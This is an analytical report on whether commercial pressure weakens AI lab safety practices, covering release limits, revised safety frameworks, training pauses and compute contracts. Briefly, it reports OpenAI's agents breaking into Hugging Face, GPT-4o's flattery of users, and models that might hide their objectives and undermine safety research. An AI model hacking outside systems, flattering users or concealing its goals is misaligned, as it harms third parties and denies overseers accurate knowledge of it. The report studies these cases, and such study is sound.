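Anthropic has kept the two products separate since then. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, and in November it did the same with version 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that the models differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and hacking. Organizations that do security or biomedical work can now apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

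### Safety or capacity?

A lab that is short of chips has a reason to present a small launch as a safety precaution, because caution reflects better on it than a shortage does. Outsiders can check the explanation by asking what the limit restricts, what would end it and whether customers can pay to avoid it.

A safety limit should depend on what people do with the model, while a capacity limit should depend on how much they use it, although a lab may also restrict heavy use to stop someone from copying its model. A safety limit should end when safeguards improve or the lab has checked the customer, and a capacity limit should end when more chips arrive. If anyone can pay to remove a limit, its purpose is probably not safety. If nobody can, the reason could still be capacity, because labs sometimes stop selling instead of raising prices.

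| Limit | What it restricts | What ends it | Can customers pay to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Who can use the model | New safeguards, according to Anthropic | No |
| Mythos 5 and later versions | Certain kinds of use | Approval of the customer | No |
| Fable 5 on subscriptions, from June 2026 | Amount of use | More capacity | Yes |
| Astra's first days, September 2026 | Who can use the model | A few days' wait | No |
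| Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Certain kinds of use | Approval of the customer | No |

Anthropic's June launch included both types of limit. The company sent risky questions to Opus 4.8 regardless of how much the customer paid. Separately, it planned to include Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers extra credits until it had enough capacity. The subscription limit was due to capacity, as Anthropic said. Businesses that paid by the token had full access from the first day.

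Safety is almost certainly the reason Anthropic still limits access to Mythos. Mythos should take about as much chip time as Fable to produce the same answer, so Anthropic saves little or no compute by selling a customer Fable instead. It also charges the same price for both. Customers can't pay to skip the approval process, though they can pay double for a faster version.

The evidence on Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic restricted it to organizations that could use it for defense, which fits the safety explanation. It also turned away companies that would presumably have paid a very high price. If a shortage of chips had been the only problem, Anthropic could have offered the model to anyone at that price, which would have reduced demand.

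But Anthropic got more chips and better safeguards at about the same time. Its accounts imply that its compute spending rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, which may mean that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run the model. Even so, Anthropic expected too much demand to include Fable in subscriptions permanently. It would probably have struggled to offer Mythos Preview to all its customers in April even if the model had been harmless.

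Safety concerns are enough to explain why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April, and nothing in the company's behavior contradicts that explanation. But a capacity shortage would have made the decision easier, because a lab gives up little revenue by withholding a model it couldn't have served widely anyway. The limited release is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic would accept a large commercial loss for safety.

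### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also combined two limits when it launched Astra. It first gave the model to a few organizations, including members of Daybreak, its program for vetted security customers. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, mentions the limited launch alongside Astra's "critical" rating for hacking, so a reader could easily take the rating as the reason for the limited launch.

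An OpenAI spokesperson also said the limited release would let the company add computing capacity, because Astra was "a very large model" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had less reason to invent this explanation than a flattering one about safety.

The timing also points to capacity. On launch day, OpenAI promised to offer Astra to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and through its API "in the coming days," without making this depend on any new safeguard. In a few days it could have noticed problems, but it couldn't have built much new protection. It didn't solve the shortage in that time either, since it had to stop selling its $200 plan a week after the launch.

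OpenAI kept its other limit after the wider release. The general version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks," and Axios reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get access to the strongest hacking abilities. Because this limit depends on the kind of work, more chips wouldn't remove it. So a headline about Astra's "restricted release" could refer to a brief shortage or a lasting safety measure.

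### Lost customers and earlier launches

Anthropic's figures measure how often its filters interrupt people, but not how many customers left or never signed up because of them. No loss is obvious from its annualized revenue, which reportedly grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, although most customers couldn't use its strongest model for two of those months. Revenue might have grown even faster with an open release, or the company might have lost some customers in biology and security without a visible effect on the total.

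Restricting a model may also bring in business. *Behold Mythos!* mentions "months of headlines" about the model's extraordinary abilities before the June launch. A company that describes its product as too powerful to sell gets publicity that ordinary advertising couldn't provide. Anthropic says its distillation filter is meant to stop others from releasing similar models without safeguards, but the filter also makes it harder for competitors to copy a product that was expensive to develop.

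The largest commercial benefit of a safeguard is that it lets a lab sell a model it would otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." It could have waited for filters that better distinguished harmless biology from dangerous biology, but that would have delayed the release.

Suppose a new model would earn a lab $100 million a week, and broad filters would reduce that revenue by 5%. Waiting four weeks for more precise filters would cost $400 million. Launching with the broad filters would cost $5 million a week, so the lab could keep them for 80 weeks before losing as much. Commercial pressure therefore favors launching early with broad filters over waiting for precise ones, and much of the burden falls on customers with unusual but legitimate needs.

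The same calculation could tempt a lab to launch with filters that miss too much. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless work, but few will notice when it lets something dangerous through.

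## Have safety commitments held when sales were at stake?

Labs have mostly kept the specific safety promises that did their business little harm, but they have loosened some of the more commercially damaging ones before having to keep them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system. Both companies have since slowed some of their training for safety reasons, OpenAI by two weeks and Anthropic by at least six. By one estimate, Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days.

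### What a lab promises

In a safety framework, a lab promises to have certain protections in place before it releases a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability or, in the worst cases, before it develops the model any further. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development. xAI had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development.

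A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises protections for such models that it calls ASL-3, which include its misuse filters and measures against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. Such a model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

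Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels," at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover misuse, AI research done by AI, and models that act against their developers' intentions.

In all three frameworks, the lab itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A lab that wants to sell a model can therefore technically keep its commitment by judging the model slightly less dangerous, or the safeguards slightly better, than it otherwise would.

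The labs can also change their commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version and a list of changes by the day it takes effect. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and advises the company's leaders, who decide, though the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind also revises its framework internally, and no regulator or customer can veto changes at any of the three companies.

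### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

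OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. This is true but incomplete. If a rival gives everyone instructions for an attack, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to provide them.

The provision also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could relax its filters until they stopped only 60% and still be well ahead of the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large change, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself, while losing customers to a product with fewer restrictions. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful condition, because outsiders could at least argue with the decision.

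Google DeepMind likewise wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy went further than most later ones. It had a series of safety levels, and according to a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. A footnote, which got much less attention than this promise, made an exception for competitors. The table follows the promise and the exception through later versions, using the current policy and Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

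| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | An "extreme emergency," such as a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | A competitor about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | For the most capable models, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead |
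| April 2026 | The same, and Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases | The same |

The main change came in February 2026, when Anthropic moved its most demanding safety standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The standards include security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights.

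Anthropic's remaining promises to delay will rarely apply in a close race. One applies only if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can show it is safe, so one competitor that cannot show this would release Anthropic from the promise.

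### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the new version. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the protections future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest security level "currently not possible."

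The broader argument is that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace, and Anthropic will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reports. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

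Anthropic says competition was one reason it weakened the promise. It describes the danger as losing influence over AI safety, though a critic might call it losing sales. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because either one would lead a company to keep up with its competitors.

The critics disagree about how bad the change was. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now disregard labs' safety promises entirely. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, also reacted badly at first but came to a more positive view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because of the exception, it had never fully promised to.

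They compare the options Anthropic would have had if its safeguards had fallen behind. It could have paused and lost ground. It could have used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little danger even if that was false. They prefer a third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They add that the old policy discouraged honesty in another way, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive requirements or a pause.

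That is a good defense of being candid in 2026, but a weaker defense of Anthropic's conduct in the previous two years. Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Many people thought this was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Some presumably chose to work for the company or buy from it partly because they believed this.

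Anthropic kept the protections it already had, so the revision doesn't show a lab removing a safeguard to sell more. But it dropped a requirement that could have mattered within months. The old policy required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy only recommends that the industry make a similar argument, and sets a higher threshold for it.

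### What Anthropic promised instead

The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

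It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments." Williams and Freund suggest the company could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing or funding for those goals. A minimum budget would be especially useful when chips are scarce.

Anthropic has met at least one of the roadmap's goals early. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal way of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates completion to October 6, after a comparison with the weaknesses that outsiders had found between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, but the goal had a deadline and a stated test, so a failure would have been hard to hide. The work also made commercial sense, since a lab with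 better filters can sell stronger models.

### OpenAI pauses, August 2026

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a lab slowing down when its framework called for safeguards. On August 7, 2026, the company found it could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and that run was still on hold when the company described the measures on August 18. Smaller training jobs continued. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

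OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice by delaying the products it expected to sell next, but the delay was short. It began selling Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the worrying test results. The company may have done enough in that time, but it set the standard itself and decided when it had met that standard.

The pause also came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. OpenAI had been training and testing them with weaker monitoring until then, so its framework hadn't led it to take precautions early enough. OpenAI may have had little choice about slowing down afterward, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away business customers.

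### Anthropic slows down, November 2026

Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident of that kind. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it started. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

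Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

The cost of the release pause depends mainly on how much more revenue the next model would have brought in. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have increased that by 10%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $800 million in revenue. The pause probably cost little at first, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. It would become expensive if a competitor released something much better.

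The safety benefit looks smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The figures are medians, and Lifland calls those for the waiting periods highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
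| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

His only figure for the six-week training delay is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Two to three days is about 5% of the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers are still running experiments, and the big run can use what they learn before it starts in January. The chips reserved for it can also do other work in the meantime. The delay may therefore cost Anthropic a good deal in sales while hardly slowing AI development.

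It could still be useful. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model, and six weeks of work on a company's defenses could prevent a theft. The estimate of two to three days measures a different benefit, the time gained by the rest of the world.

The 14-day wait could do more, because it applies to every new model and delays the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a law requiring a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. The law would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so the difference suggests how long the company is willing to wait when they don't have to.

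One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had any inside evidence. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety, which would be harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

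### The October filing

Anthropic had sounded less willing to slow down a month earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that slowing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own." Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but in his reading it would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

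This reading was too strong, since Anthropic did slow some work on its own with the November measures. But it was right about the larger choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He would accept a short delay by Anthropic alone but wants laws for anything longer.

Companies also have reasons to describe themselves differently to different readers. A prospectus has to warn investors about everything that could hurt the business, while Amodei's essay about slowing down addresses lawmakers and the public. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and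 sometimes doesn't. That fits the evidence better than the view that Anthropic always makes sacrifices or the view that its claims are only marketing.

### Twice as fast

While Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, its own development was speeding up. After examining the company for 11 weeks, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

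A lab working at twice the old pace makes two years of progress in one year. Losing three days of that year would reduce that progress by less than 1%.

The finding also tests Anthropic's framework, because a doubling is close to one of its thresholds. Since July 2026, the company has counted a model as crossing the threshold for automated research if it meets three conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the best earlier rate achieved without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible, and likely that the pace will keep increasing.

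In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster but hadn't yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of slightly under two times, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it, but it also called a speedup of more than two times "plausible." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

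METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it was using in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has already met its definition of dramatic acceleration, and notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" that definition. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

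With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible, and telling the public "about two" would have been more informative. The case shows how a lab can stay on the convenient side of a threshold without saying anything false. Anthropic had also revised this threshold in April and July. Under the July change, it no longer counts as crossing the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for that change, and a real doubling of the overall pace would still count.

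Anthropic could keep selling and training models after crossing the threshold, but it would have to do extra security, monitoring and alignment work, and get an outside review if the public version of the next report left out important information. The company let METR see the private report anyway and publish its disagreement. METR's May review of an earlier report (METR, 2026) had already found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

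### What the law adds

Two laws now turn parts of these voluntary promises into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following that framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

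SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework but lets the company decide what goes in it. A developer that makes an important change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though it would make quietly ignoring such a promise risky for a lab.

Anthropic also handles SB 53 and similar laws through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one called the Frontier Compliance Framework. If the legal duty covers only that framework, Anthropic could break a promise in the better-known policy without breaking the law. Keeping the documents separate also lets the company promise more in the voluntary policy, since a lab is less likely to write down an ambitious goal if missing it could lead to a fine.

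The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can comply by following a code of practice, which requires signatories to define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, enough to affect a launch decision.

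By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have penalized a lab for breaking its own framework. Both sets of penalties are new, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how well labs have behaved or how strict regulators will be.

### Which promises are worth something?

A promise is better evidence of restraint if it is specific enough to break, keeping it requires the lab to give something up, and outsiders can check whether the lab did so. The table applies these tests to the main commitments.

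| Commitment | Specific? | Costly? | Kept? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Partly, since it left the higher safety levels undefined | Potentially very | Withdrawn before it applied | Hardly |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Yes | Yes, though the filters now use much less compute | Yes, since May 2025 | Partly, by trying to get around them |
| Anthropic's goal for testing its filters | Yes, with a deadline | Modestly | Yes, early | Only through Anthropic's report |
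| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | Loosely | Yes, including the two-week pause | Apparently | Mostly through OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Yes | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars | Not over yet | Only with inside access |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Loosely | Depends on how long it lasts | So far | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Unclear | Too early to tell | Only with inside access |

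OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team would do badly on most of these tests. It was expensive and vague, and outsiders learned about the refused requests only because people who knew the team talked to a reporter.

Anthropic has not yet added any of its November measures to its framework. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current, and Amodei wrote only that the company hopes to formalize the new steps over time. Until it does, the company can drop them without a board vote or an entry in its list of changes. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by January 15, 2027, for policies on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

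Anyone will be able to see whether Anthropic releases a new frontier model to the public before it has better filters. Only people with inside access could tell whether it started the delayed training run early or used a new model for research on its tenth day. The evaluators now working inside the company could publish findings on both if their agreements allow it. Employees can anonymously report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not of promises outside it. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

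## Does commercial revenue support safety research or weaken it?

Revenue pays for safety research on a scale donations never reached, but at Anthropic it pays for about 16 times as much other research, much of it meant to make models stronger. Anthropic has signed about $900 billion of contracts, mostly for computing, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with no duty to earn profits can replace most or all of the directors, but neither body is publicly known to have used that power to delay a model. Google doesn't need AI sales to fund its research, yet it hasn't clearly been more careful. Competition therefore probably matters more than the source of funding.

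### Who pays for the research?

Until recently, investors covered a large part of Anthropic's costs. The company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). In 2026 revenue from customers came close to covering all its costs, and the company had an operating profit in the second quarter and a smaller loss in the third.

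Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. By his count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. Its accounts also show a non-cash loss of about $80 billion, because a rise in Anthropic's stock increased the recorded value of notes that were due to convert into shares.

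Donors never provided money on this scale. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, says it received about $130 million in donations in total. Going by Anthropic's 6% estimate, Anthropic spent almost three times that amount on compute for safety research in the first half of 2026.

The best reply to the claim that revenue supports safety research is that customers don't pay for that research in particular. Managers decide how much of the revenue goes to it, and no contract or law sets a minimum. Outsiders can also do some safety research cheaply. The researchers who measured flattery in commercial chatbots needed only the access that any customer can buy, but they couldn't study what happens inside the models, which usually requires a lab's cooperation.

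### What labs learn from strong models and real users

Some dangers appear only in the strongest models. For example, nobody could have tested safeguards against GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities on a model without those abilities. A lab can study a model without selling it, but it still has to pay to build it.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models also increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warns that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives. Stronger models may therefore produce more safety research while making some of the results harder to trust.

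Selling a model also exposes problems that a lab's own tests miss. OpenAI's tests didn't catch the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but users noticed it within days. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company learned how skilled attackers combine an AI agent with ordinary hacking tools, behavior that is hard to reproduce in a test.

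But those attackers could use Claude Code because Anthropic was selling it, and Anthropic learned from attacks that harmed real targets. A limited release, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, lets a lab learn with less risk, but it learns less about misuse because vetted security companies don't use a model the way criminals do.

### The "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry if others have reason to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He gives hiring as an example. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, a few candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once several have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

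He gives no count and names no practice, so his account is hard to check directly. Safety frameworks are the best documented example of a practice that spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and other companies did the same. Job candidates can't be the only reason, because governments were also involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and California and the EU have since written parts of them into law.

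Anthropic's original promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind didn't spread. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some of their protections depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic later withdrew the promise. A few employees can write a framework in a few months, but keeping that promise could have made a lab lose its position in the market. The Race to the Top probably works for practices that take little effort or that recruits and customers like, and works badly when copying a practice means losing sales.

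Anthropic's practice of letting outside evaluators work inside the company will be a harder test. Amodei notes that the White House accord of September 2026 advocated similar steps for other companies, but the accord has no penalties, so labs that dislike the idea can delay adopting it.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence on the others, it also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. This weakens the argument for staying in front. If a lab in third place kept most of its influence, it could slow down somewhat without losing much of its effect on safety, but nobody has measured how much influence it would keep.

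### What else the money buys

If the July week that Anthropic measured was typical, about $16 of research compute went to other research for every $1 that went to safety. If revenue doubled and the proportions stayed the same, safety researchers would get twice as many chips but would probably have less time before the models become dangerous. Whether they would be better off depends on whether they mainly lack chips or time.

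Anthropic could answer that if it sold less, other labs would serve the same customers and spend the money less carefully. This is a fair point about any one company's decision, but every lab can make the same argument, which is how companies end up in a race none of them would have chosen.

Commercial success also changes who has influence inside a lab. Jan Leike complained in 2024 that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Anthropic's employees also have a personal financial stake because they receive much of their pay in shares. The stock now trades publicly, so they can see each day how investors react to a delay.

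Still, a company that depends on sales can turn some down. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk." Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo buying its products.

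Anthropic's dispute with the government is the clearest public support for Amodei's claim that the company has given up revenue on principle. But the government was one of many customers, and Anthropic's total sales grew sharply in the same months, so the dispute doesn't show how the company would act if a principle threatened most of its revenue.

### Adding up Anthropic's contracts

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ widely, mostly because reporters counted at different times and only some included leases.

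| Total | Source and date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September 2026 | Deals with six partners over about ten years |
| $542–567 billion | First public prospectus, October 26 | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 28 | Probably cloud purchases plus leases that hadn't started |
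| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, early November | All purchase and lease commitments |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, November 10 | The same, updated |

The first total, about $518 billion, is the sum of the amounts in a Reuters report that KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026): $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for leases of equipment related to the chipmaker Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and more than $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total even if it doesn't use the capacity. The main exception is the xAI deals, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

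Anthropic kept signing contracts after that draft. Forlini puts its deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI, at up to $120.5 billion by October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the guaranteed payments to Google and Microsoft also rose, to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion. Forlini's $567 billion is the upper end of her range for future compute and infrastructure.

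The jump to $800 billion probably comes from leases. Kahn reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. By June 30 Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). These add up to about $796 billion. Kahn's total, including chip leases, is at most $750 billion, so the two reports must count some leases differently.

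The newest figure, $900.9 billion, doesn't cover everything Anthropic may have to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments not included in the earlier amendment's total. Counting those, the company expects to pay more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic won't pay all of this soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Sean adds that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so it pays later if a data center is late.

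### What if customers leave?

In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn, less than a sixth of what it owed for compute and other commitments over the following year. The company is offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Anthropic says in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

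In December 2025, before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, Amodei described how he handles this risk. A lab has to order chips years before it knows how much demand it will have. If it orders too few, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too many, it may not be able to pay for them. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which would mean about a one-in-ten chance, by its own forecast, that revenue falls short of the plan.

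Anthropic held $131 billion in October and raised another $79 billion, before fees, from its share offering, for a total of about $210 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, or $68 billion a year, scheduled payments would exceed revenue by a total of about $163 billion by the end of 2030. That would leave $47 billion for staff and everything else. If revenue instead fell by a third and stayed there, the money would run out in the spring of 2030, even if Anthropic spent nothing on staff. Canceling the SpaceX deals would help, and so would the $26 billion share placement that the company planned alongside the offering.

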